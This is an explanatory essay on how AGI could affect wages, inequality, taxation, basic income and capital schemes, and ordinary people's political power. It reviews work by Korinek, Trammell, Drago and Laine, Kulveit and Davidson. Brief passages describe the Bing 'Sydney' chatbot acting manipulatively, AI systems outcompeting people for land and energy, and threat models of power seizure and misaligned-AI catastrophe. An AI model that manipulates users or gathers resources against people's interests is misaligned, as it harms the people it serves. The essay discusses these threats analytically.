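Wages do worse when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as minerals or land, that earns 10% of income. Even if some tasks always remain for people, and automation is slow enough that wages would rise forever without the fixed factor, wages now peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. As capital accumulates against the fixed supply, the return on new machines falls until nobody wants to invest in more of them, so capital no longer keeps up with continuing automation.

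Automated research has the opposite effect. If machines do enough of the research, technology improves faster and faster, and wages rise with it even after labour is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh think that fixed factors would eventually limit both production and research, but they leave it to others to model the two effects together. Their results therefore do not show which effect would be stronger, or how long workers might do well before the limits applied.

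They also consider a government that deliberately slows automation to keep wages growing. In their 20-year scenario, the government would start slowing it in year 14. Wages would then rise instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

The final wage in their model is the weakest part of the argument. Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that it depends on an arbitrary mathematical choice. To describe an economy in which machines can replace people completely, Korinek and Suh change one parameter of today's economy and hold another fixed. Holding a different one fixed would be just as reasonable and could give almost any final wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed, in discussion, that the choice had no particular justification. The model still gives a good reason why wages might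 fall as people run out of tasks that only they can do, but it can't show whether the fitter could then buy groceries.

### Hanson's model and the horses

Robin Hanson had reached a similar conclusion by 2001. In the simplest model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, competition ties human wages to the price of computers once it becomes profitable to build machines that replace workers. If that price halves every two years, so does the wage, and a worker on $100 a day earns about $3 ten years later. Hanson notes that wages might fall below what people need to survive if machines cost less to sustain.

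With growth assumptions that Hanson considers conservative, world output grows by 45% a year after the change, compared with 4.3% before it. Wages and output move in opposite directions, as they do in Barnett's example, and for a related reason. Hanson assumes that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. But in his model, if customers always spend 5% of world output on services that only people can provide, wages rise with output and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

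Hanson's model is more useful for its mechanism than for its timing. To show that such rapid growth was not absurd, he cited his own projection from historical trends. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

He also mentions the horses that lost their work to engines, a comparison that Christiano and Smith make too. The world now has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has about 90% fewer.

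In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) replies to Barnett that people differ from horses in several ways that protect their wages. He argues that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every job, while AI has much larger advantages in some tasks than in others, so people can specialise. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And because people own the AI, they may spend the profits on things other people make.

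These differences are real, but they protect the fitter less than Tabarrok suggests. The robot in the earlier example was much better at panels than at cupboards, yet her wage fell from $100 to $10 when robots became cheap. A comment on the essay's LessWrong copy, *What about the horses*, similarly objects that engines did not have to be equally superior at everything, because factories could produce more engines wherever they had even a slight advantage. Explanations of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers, which is a poor assumption for machines that other machines can build.

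Tabarrok's point about technology is stronger. A farmer with a tractor earns a good living even though food has become cheap, because she produces much more of it. If AI gives the fitter tools that raise her output faster than they lower the price of a fitted kitchen, her wage rises. Tabarrok concedes that his case would weaken if AI stopped getting smarter while robotics advanced rapidly. Firms could then have fairly expensive robots that replaced many workers but did little to speed up innovation or make society richer.

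Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote for pensions. The comparison with horses is therefore a fair warning about the market value of labour, but weak evidence that people would die out as their wages fell.

### Why the wage models disagree

Trammell disputes the intuition that nobody will pay a person a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's valuable work, it is worth a lot, and power companies can charge a lot for it. Cheap robots in a single trade lower its wages because they flood the market for one product. When robots expand every trade at once, demand for each product grows too, so wages need not fall.

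Trammell shows that the result depends on whether machines replace people perfectly or still complement them a little, and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double. The table gives the effect on wages in his basic case, where capital is plentiful and interchangeable and no new technology specifically makes people more productive.

| If labour and capital double, output | Machines replace people perfectly | Machines still complement people a little |
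|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages fall | Wages may rise or fall |
| Doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages rise |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run forecast belongs in the top left, the only case in which wages reliably fall. In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett agreed that the conditions for this case were almost exactly his own. He considers them fairly plausible, while Trammell stresses how many must hold at once.

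Other work also finds that the answer depends on how easily machines can replace people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about 3. This elasticity measures how readily employers switch from one to the other when their relative cost changes, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. If AI replaced labour only as readily as one of these groups replaces the other, wages would rise in this model, but nobody can measure the elasticity for AGI because it does not exist yet.

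*An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a blog post, reports a theoretical finding that favours the optimists. Under assumptions its authors call plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower everyone's wages, and it raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. They say data support this condition, but it might not hold in the early phase that Barnett describes, when factories and railways are scarce and therefore expensive.

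Wages can also fall when machines complement people and doubling all inputs doubles output, if there is more than one kind of capital. An investor can buy tools for kitchen fitters or put the money into a fully automated factory. Suppose a fitter's output rises with the square root of the tools she has, and the return on automated factories doubles. Investors then move money out of tools until the remaining tools earn the doubled return. In Trammell's equations, each worker ends up with a quarter of the tools and half the wage. Better tools for people could offset this if they improved fast enough to compete with the factories. In the same exchange, Trammell told Barnett that this shift of investment might make him the more pessimistic of the two about wages.

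Restrepo's model implies that average wages do not fall. It differs from Barnett's mainly in that only compute and human skill are scarce in it. It has no railways or factories that could lag behind the supply of AGI, and no land that could run short. If land is removed from Barnett's formula and labour and capital grow together, the wage stays the same, so his long-run decline disappears.

Restrepo's proof fails once the workers in his zone without AGI have to rent land. Suppose the zone would have produced $100 million a year before AGI and paid $10 million of it in rent. After the thousandfold expansion in the first row of Barnett's example, the same land rents for about $5 billion. The workers can't pay that out of $100 million, so the zone closes. Restrepo accepts that other scarce resources undermine the proof, but he expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand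 the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues point out that AI would then have to substitute for materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Trammell considers the pressure from natural resources weak for now, because they account for a fairly small share of income. If land's share in the example were 2% instead of 10%, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would lower the wage by only 13%. But if people and machines both need land and nothing can replace it, landowners will receive a larger share of the economy's income as the number of machines grows.

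## The view that ownership and public payments can replace wages

A person can live without a wage, as small children and many pensioners do. The kitchen fitter could still buy groceries after robots took over her trade if she owned some of the robots, or if the government paid her out of what they produced. Barnett can therefore expect wages below subsistence without predicting starvation. An economy run by machines might produce so much that a small share of its output would keep everybody alive. The hard part is getting that share to people who own nothing, have no work to sell and may live in a country with no AI industry to tax.

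### The cost of supporting everyone

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. These are international dollars at 2021 prices, each of which buys as much in any country as a US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Paying $3 a day to all 8.3 billion people would cost

3 × 365 × 8.3 billion = about $9.1 trillion a year

World output in the same units is roughly $175 trillion a year, so the payments would take about 5% of it. (Using output at market exchange rates, which is smaller and in a different unit, would overstate the share.) If output rose tenfold while prices and population stayed the same, the payments would take about 0.5%.

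But $3 a day is a very low standard. The World Bank bases it on the national poverty lines of the poorest countries, and it is too little to rent a bed in most rich countries. The table also includes the Bank's $8.30 line for upper-middle-income countries and the $30 a day that the fitter needs for food and rent.

| Daily payment to everyone | Share of world output now | After a tenfold rise in output | After the same rise, if necessities cost five times as much |
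|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| $8.30 | 14% | 1.4% | 7% |
| $30 | 52% | 5% | 26% |

Paying everyone in the world $30 a day would take half of what the world now produces. If the world were ten times as rich, it would take 5%. Both figures overstate the burden, because a rich person who receives $30 and pays $30 more in tax adds nothing to the net cost.

The last column accounts for machines' need for land and energy. Food, housing and heating may become more expensive relative to everything else if solar farms and data centres spread over farmland. At five times the price, $30 worth of necessities costs $150, and supplying them to everyone takes about a quarter of the larger output. If their price rose tenfold, as much as output, supplying them would take the same share of output as today. The payments would themselves limit the loss of farmland to some extent, because farmers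 will grow food rather than sell their land to data centre operators only if people can pay enough for the food.

The world average also hides large differences between countries. In a country that produces $2,000 per person a year, giving everyone $3 a day would take 55% of output. Supporting everyone is cheap for the world as a whole, but it would be cheap for that country only if others paid most of the bill.

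### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income came from property, how people lived would depend on what they already owned. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel collect the US figures in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe at least as much as they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%.

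If everybody held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as the labour share fell to zero. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because people with little wealth mostly own assets that would gain little from AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, typically their own homes. A cheap house isn't used to make chips, robots or energy. Its land wouldn't be worth much without neighbours either, since the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The companies likely to gain most from AI are often private, and ordinary savers can't buy shares in them. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

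Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might reach something like 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. People would not necessarily starve even at 0.95, since in a rich enough economy everyone could have $30 a day while a few people had millions. But the quarter of people with no net wealth would have no income from property, however fast the stock market rose.

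### The old check on inequality

In 2013, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers and so additional capital was of little use without more people to use it.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers (L) and 100 machines (K). If production needs both, let output be 2KL / (K + L). If machines can replace workers completely, let output be (K + L) / 2. In both cases, output starts at 100 and the owners of the machines receive half. Suppose the owners then save enough to double the number of machines.

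| | Output | Income of machine owners | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Twice the machines, workers still needed | 133 | 44 | 89 |
| Twice the machines, workers replaceable | 150 | 100 | 50 |

In an example where the number of machines doubles while workers are still needed, there are too few people to operate them all. Each machine earns so much less that the owners' total income falls, while wages rise by 78%. Saving by the rich funds new machines, so it has tended to raise other people's pay. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, most of which suggest that today's economy still needs workers in this way. Once machines can do without workers, each added machine earns as much as the existing ones, so doubling their number doubles the owners' income and workers gain nothing.

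Small differences between owners then compound. Suppose machines return 20% a year, and one family reinvests half of its income while another reinvests nine-tenths. Their fortunes grow by 10% and 18% a year, so if they start equal, the second family is about eight times as rich as the first after 30 years. A family that spends its capital would have no wages to rebuild it.

Poor countries lose something similar. Over the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers with too little equipment, and importing machines and know-how made those workers much more productive. If machines don't need workers, a large workforce attracts no investment, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Some poor countries have minerals or oil, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners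 own many of them (about half in South Africa).

### Would a tax on capital hurt workers?

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They expect such a tax to be easier to justify than taxes on work, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but an automated economy would not depend on their doing so.

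In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He points out that capital's share of income rises when machines can replace workers more easily, but it need not reach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly, the labour share reaches zero only if capital grows without limit, and investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss in value plus a reward for waiting. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If limited land or energy ever pushes the return below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with workers still receiving 20% or 30% of income.

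Albrecht objects that savers can respond to the tax by not saving. The example above shows how this hurts workers. With 200 machines and workers still needed, each machine earns 0.22. Suppose owners insist on keeping that much and the government starts taking half. Each machine must now earn 0.44, which it can do only if the number of machines falls to about 112. Wages then fall from 89 to 56. The tax raises 25, but even if the government gives it all to the workers, they end up with 81, less than before. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their machines abroad, but it would not make them build more.

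This argument is strong for a period in which most people still earn wages, which Albrecht thinks could last for decades. It is much weaker for the fitter. If nobody will hire her at a wage she can live on, she loses little from a tax that lowers wages, and her part of the 25 may be all she has. In the table's last row, wages don't depend on the number of machines, so having fewer machines would not lower them. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from saving. The best time to tax capital heavily would therefore be after wages have stopped supporting people, but a government that waits until then would have to pass the law despite opposition from owners who have already become much richer.

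### Income goes to whatever stays scarce

"Capital" covers many things, and a tax on the wrong one may raise nothing. The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka address this in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their framework, production needs hardware to act and instructions to direct it:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, K is hardware (including robots and compute), H is human mental work, and AI is software. The function G combines H and AI into instructions. Hardware and instructions are complements. A bakery, for instance, needs both ovens and recipes.

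Once AI can do every essential task, human labour is no longer scarce, because software can supply all the instructions and is easy to copy. Producers then compete for hardware. In the long run, the share of income going to hardware owners rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero. Growiec and colleagues think AI companies may receive a very large share for a while, until hardware limits production.

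They conclude that a policy has lasting effects only if it reaches the income from compute and robots. This conclusion depends on software staying cheap. If one company owned the only system good enough to run a factory, it could charge a high price for it, and the framework does not address such market power. The framework also omits land and energy. If robots can build more robots and chips but cannot make more land, the same reasoning implies that income eventually goes to landowners.

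The framework also has a term for income that the population never receives. Suppose a country's economy produces 100 a year and foreign companies keep 60, leaving its people 40 to live on. They would still have 40 if an AI system that nobody controls earned the 60 and spent it on more robots, assuming it respected the property they have left. Foreign-owned AI and autonomous AI therefore have the same effect on the income of a population that owns neither. The gap between rich and poor within the country might even narrow while the country lost most of its income, because none of the biggest earners would be local people.

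A government in this position can't rely on taxing or sharing out its citizens' assets, so it has to raise revenue from AI where people use it or where the machines are located.

### Cash, shares or compute

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues note that an equal payment does not by itself change the gaps between people's incomes, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Who pays matters less for survival, since $30 a day feeds the fitter whichever tax it comes from. But a fixed payment can lose value without anyone voting to cut it. If the prices of necessities rise 5% a year and the payment stays at $30, it buys about half as much after 14 years. Owners who pay for it would have reason to lobby against raising it.

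Universal basic capital gives people a share of productive assets, and they live partly on the returns. Berggruen and Gardels recommend it in *Universal Basic Capital* as a way to give everybody a stake in the technology when wages no longer spread prosperity. The returns grow with the economy without a yearly political decision. Growiec and colleagues prefer it to a basic income partly because it changes who owns capital as well as who gets the income. They add that people must not be able to sell their shares. Otherwise someone might sell hers to pay for an operation and have nothing to live on the next year, while somebody richer collected the returns.

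A government can also hold the shares itself, in a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion, or about $20,600 per American. At a return of 5%, it would pay each person about $1,000 a year. To pay $30 a day, the fund would have to grow roughly elevenfold. Sanders cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as models, but Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance those funds. Timing may also be a problem. The fund would pay well only if the companies became enormously more valuable, so although it would protect people if AI took over the whole economy, it would offer very little to someone who loses her job next year.

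Compute grants would give everyone some computing capacity to use or rent out. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warns of a narrower problem, that justice and opportunity may go to whoever has the largest AI budget. Landlords already hire lawyers when their tenants can't, and better AI for landlords would widen the gap. A compute grant could help a tenant contest an eviction, but relying on it for income is riskier. If the price of compute halves every two years, a fixed amount that rents for $30 a day today will rent for about $1 in ten years. The grant would therefore have to be a share of all compute, which makes it a form of universal basic capital held in a single asset.

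| | What funds it | Who can end it | Whom it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxes | Any government that controls the budget | Foreigners, including most people in countries without AI |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on shares the state owns | A government that sells the shares or spends the returns on something else | People who need money before the shares pay much |
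| Universal basic capital | Returns on shares that people own | A government that seizes the shares, or companies that stop paying dividends | People born later, unless newborns get shares too |
| Compute grants | Compute that the state owns or buys | The government, or whoever runs the data centre | People who can neither use their compute nor rent it out |

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such schemes by how much control of the capital they give to citizens. With a basic income, people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public fund, the state also has a shareholder's vote, and it receives dividends even if the company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the votes and receive the dividends themselves. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine also giving each citizen a switch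 that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment, so that people could withhold machines as they now withhold labour in a strike. They recognise that putting such switches in critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous, and offer the idea mainly to show what tangible control over capital would mean in the extreme case.

A government could give people shares, or it could pay them cash and let them buy shares if they wanted the security. One argument for giving shares is that people may save too little because they are used to being able to work. Another is that widespread ownership protects others besides the owner, since a few people who controlled most of the machines could use them to dominate everybody else. Whether a government would keep paying people it doesn't need is a separate dispute, but shares are harder to cancel quietly than cash payments, although shareholders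 would still rely on courts to enforce their ownership.

### What governments could tax

Any legislature can repeal a tax. Revenue can also disappear without a vote, if the taxed thing moves abroad or stops being worth much.

| Tax on | Who pays | How the revenue could shrink | Which countries it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Sellers or users of AI | Software becomes very cheap | Those where few people use AI |
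| Robots and compute | Owners of the hardware | Owners build elsewhere | Those with few machines |
| Land | Landowners | Land loses value | Those with little valuable land or few minerals |
| Wealth | Rich people | Owners move their wealth or save less | Those with few rich residents |

A token tax is a charge on each use of an AI model. Irwin, Wu and Barez favour it in *Token Taxes* because a government can collect it where people use AI, wherever the company hosts the model, which helps countries that own no AI. Growiec and colleagues expect the revenue to matter early on and then fade as software's share of income falls. But if competition has already pushed the price of AI down to the cost of providing it, a foreign company can't absorb the tax, and local customers pay it through higher prices.

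Taxes on robots and compute fall on what Growiec and colleagues expect to stay scarce. But factories that don't need workers can go almost anywhere, and Trammell and Patel add that fast growth makes it easier for investors to leave. An investor with equal amounts in two countries may put all new investment into the one with the lower tax. That country would then hold twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade at a return of 5%, but after no more than a year at a return of 100%. Countries can now punish a tax haven at little cost to themselves because its economy is small. But a country that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow all the others and ignore or threaten them.

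Governments could make evasion harder by charging companies before they build the machines. In a plan that Growiec and colleagues discuss, governments cap the total number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would work much like a hardware tax that funds a basic income, but companies could build only in special zones, so inspectors would only have to watch those. Countries would also have to agree on the cap, and each would gain by secretly exceeding it. A tax on electricity would be a cruder substitute, but it would need no new inspectors because power companies already meter electricity use.

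Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Trammell and Patel doubt that a land tax could do much about inequality, because owners would give up land if the tax exceeded the rent, and land and other natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income. But 5% would matter a great deal for survival, because after a tenfold rise in output it would pay every person in the world about $29 a day, nearly what the fitter needs. If machines made land scarcer, rents would rise, so the tax would raise more money when food and housing became more expensive. To fund these payments, governments would have to take almost all the rent, separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system, and send much of the money abroad. The first two are hard, and the third has no precedent on this scale.

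A wealth tax reaches every kind of asset, including shares in software companies, but capital can move to avoid it and savers can save less. Trammell and Patel think large inheritances are a better target, because people tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it does not discourage them from saving.

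Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would start by taxing consumption instead. A steady tax on what people buy doesn't discourage saving, so it avoids most of Albrecht's objection, and it also collects from people who live off capital. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax is hard on them unless they get the money back. Korinek and Lockwood expect the consumption tax to fail at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems, which don't buy consumer goods, produce most of the value and use a growing part of it themselves. They would then tax the AI systems directly and treat the problem as one of harvesting, since taking more now leaves less capital to grow for later. The right rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income in the future.

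### What economists advise

Some of the most detailed advice comes from people who work for AI companies. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by how much each would improve people's welfare and democratic power, whether it would work in different futures, and whether a government could carry it out. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would owe a lot of money under several of the taxes above.

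A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and gradually withdraws the payment as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees a household $2,000 a month and takes back 50 cents for each dollar it earns. A household with no wage gets $2,000, one that earns $1,500 gets $1,250, and one that earns $4,000 gets nothing. The scheme is appealing when future wages are uncertain, because it costs little if they hold up and becomes close to a basic income, without a new law, if they collapse. It doesn't solve the funding problem, because it would cost the most when there were the fewest wages to tax. The paper based its recommendation on a comparison produced by an automated evaluation with multiple agents, and that comparison is more useful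 as an organised set of arguments than as evidence of how the policies would perform.

Anthropic also proposes to wait and see, with a tiered policy framework for the US. Each tier is meant to allow time to judge whether the next is necessary, and the last addresses what to do if work no longer provides an income. Waiting keeps the government from taxing capital while that would still hurt workers. But the people who depend most on the final tier would be asking for it when they had the least bargaining power.

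Concern about the problem now extends well beyond the companies. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's open letter *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek was one of its four organisers. AP reports that hundreds of people signed it, including some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories warn of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, which could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. The letter is good evidence that leading economists take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't support any particular scheme because, as Fortune (2026) notes, it is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions.

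The signatories ask for institutions and incentives that steer AI towards complementing people. If that worked, most people would keep earning and need much less support. Trammell and Patel think this approach is hopeless as a permanent solution. If people remain necessary while the economy keeps growing, their wages keep rising, and every rise makes it more profitable to build a machine that replaces them.

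## The view that people who are not needed lose political power

A law can give the kitchen fitter $30 a day or a share in a robot factory, and a later law can take either away. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* that owning something often just means that a state or a company has a record of it in a database. The fitter can live on her dividend only as long as somebody makes the company pay it.

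People have leverage over governments through their votes, strikes and taxes, and because governments rely on some of them as soldiers and police. Pessimists argue that this leverage weakens once machines do the work. If they are right, the safety of income from property or the state depends on how much power people still have to defend it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

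Suppose the government spends $10,000 on training the fitter, and her pay rises by $4,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $1,200 a year and recovers the cost in a little over eight years. If nobody will hire her afterwards, it never recovers the money, whereas a power line to a data centre would still bring in tax. Parents might want human teachers as much as ever, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund schools, or to pay for health care that keeps people fit for work.

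People also lose leverage when their work is no longer needed. If kitchen fitters strike today, their employers lose sales, but a strike would have no effect if robots fitted the kitchens. Refusing to pay taxes would also become less effective. If half of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages and a fifth of workers refuse to pay, the government loses 10% of its revenue. If only 5% of its revenue comes from wages, it loses 1%.

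Drago and Laine argue for some steps of this chain and assume others.

| Step | What they argue | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI | Firms that keep more expensive staff lose to competitors | Machines will eventually do nearly every job, including physical ones |
| Revenue comes from AI | Companies that make or use AI will earn most of the income | Governments will manage to tax them |
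| Education and health stop paying for themselves | People who earn nothing pay no income tax | Governments spend mainly to get a return |
| Strikes and tax revolts lose force | Nobody needs the work or the taxes that people withhold | People find no other leverage that works as well |
| Rulers need citizens less, and neglect them | Past technologies changed how rulers treated people | Elections will not make up for the lost leverage |

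The most detailed argument is about the loss of jobs. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their scenario, firms first stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff, and then managers. They say their most speculative case is a firm with no human staff.

Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if governments began to rely on corporate taxes the way oil-rich countries rely on oil. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. But AI companies may be able to move abroad, and a government that cannot tax them has no money for the fitter, even if it wants to help her.

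They argue from history that rulers respond to such incentives. The historian Ian Morris argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards strict hierarchies, whereas industry favoured states that had educated workers and efficient markets. Weapons had similar effects. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. Democracy may likewise have spread partly because it made states rich and strong, in which case it could retreat if machines made states richer and stronger without it.

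This is decent evidence that technology shapes politics over centuries, but much weaker evidence about what an existing democracy would do in the twenty years after its jobs disappeared. Governments already pay pensioners who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that institutions change slowly, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on elections losing their power, which they argue for far less thoroughly than the loss of jobs.

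They don't expect abundance to solve the problem either. They argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and international tensions have risen even though the world has never been richer.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that it could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. They think the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

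Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep economies and states aligned partly on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and states have never been able to run without people. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

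Businesses supply what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI did the work, households would earn less from work, and companies would have more reason to sell to one another. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people buy 70 of it. If it grows to 1,000 and people buy 140, they are twice as rich, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich.

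Culture has also depended on people. Songs, recipes and religions spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and spread ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved in a moody and sometimes manipulative way. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then make another company's model behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spread because machines could reproduce it easily, not because it benefited people.

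A state needs taxes, which gives it a reason to keep its people productive. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and officials and judges, who have some discretion in applying the law. AI could generate the revenue, do the policing and draft the laws. Even dictators have needed people for this work, so Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove a limit on state power that has held under every kind of government so far.

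*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a stage that might come earlier. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, people could lose influence while many of them still have jobs.

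A loss in one area then spreads to the others. Companies that replace their workers grow richer and can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair the damage can also spread it. If the government replaces lost wages with public payments, people have an income again, but they now depend on the state just as it comes to depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They stress that people lose economic leverage over the state while the state also gains leverage over them, because it can stop paying.

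### A country that lives on AI taxes

The following invented country combines pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It gets 80% of its revenue from five AI companies and pays every adult $30 a day. Machines have replaced most of its police. At first, nearly everybody is better off, because crime has fallen and the payments arrive on time.

The companies then ask to build data centres on farmland. The finance ministry's AI system recommends agreeing, since the project will raise revenue and a neighbouring country would gladly take it. Food prices and rents rise, and $30 a day no longer covers the fitter's needs. She joins thousands of others blocking the roads into the capital. A generation earlier, a general strike would have stopped the economy, and police officers with relatives in the crowd might have refused to clear it. Now production continues, and the machines clear the roads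 by noon.

An opposition party promises to raise the payment. Most voters get their news from AI systems that the five companies run, and the news stresses how much the promise would cost. The party wins anyway. Its ministers then learn that two of the companies will leave if taxes go up, and they drop the promise. Every AI system in the story has done what its operator wanted, and nobody intended the fitter to go hungry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes such a state as "effective, yet lacking mechanisms of democratic participation and governance".

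The election is the weakest part of the story, because a majority of hungry voters could choose a government that accepts the loss of two companies and feeds people from what the other three pay. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, responded to this objection in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects every party to promise to protect people from AI, but he also expects competition with other countries to stop the winning party from doing so. He notes that voters don't get a say on everything, since nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

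Duvenaud adds that governments would have new reasons to restrict freedom. Today they can tolerate protests because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do all day, he thinks a state that let them protest as effectively as they can now would collapse. People who all lived on the same fixed pot of public money would also have less reason to defend each other's right to speak, because anyone who argued successfully for a larger share would be taking it from the rest. Wiblin points out that people would be losing their power just when they had more time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agrees, and says this is why governments would crack down. But it also means that people could still make trouble for the government after they stopped working, at least until the machines were good enough to stop them.

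### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who also studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, replied to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that governments may lose their incentive to serve citizens, and that power could end up with a few business owners and officials. But he doubts that those few would lose it too. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the US and China and the heads of the top AI companies could lose power if AI is aligned with the people in charge of it. There are only dozens of these leaders, they would have truthful AI systems to warn them, and they could make deals. He guesses that an outcome in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

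This matters a great deal for the future of humanity, but it should give the fitter little comfort, because she loses her power whether it passes to fifty people or to none. She might be somewhat safer with fifty, since some of them might care whether other people have enough to eat.

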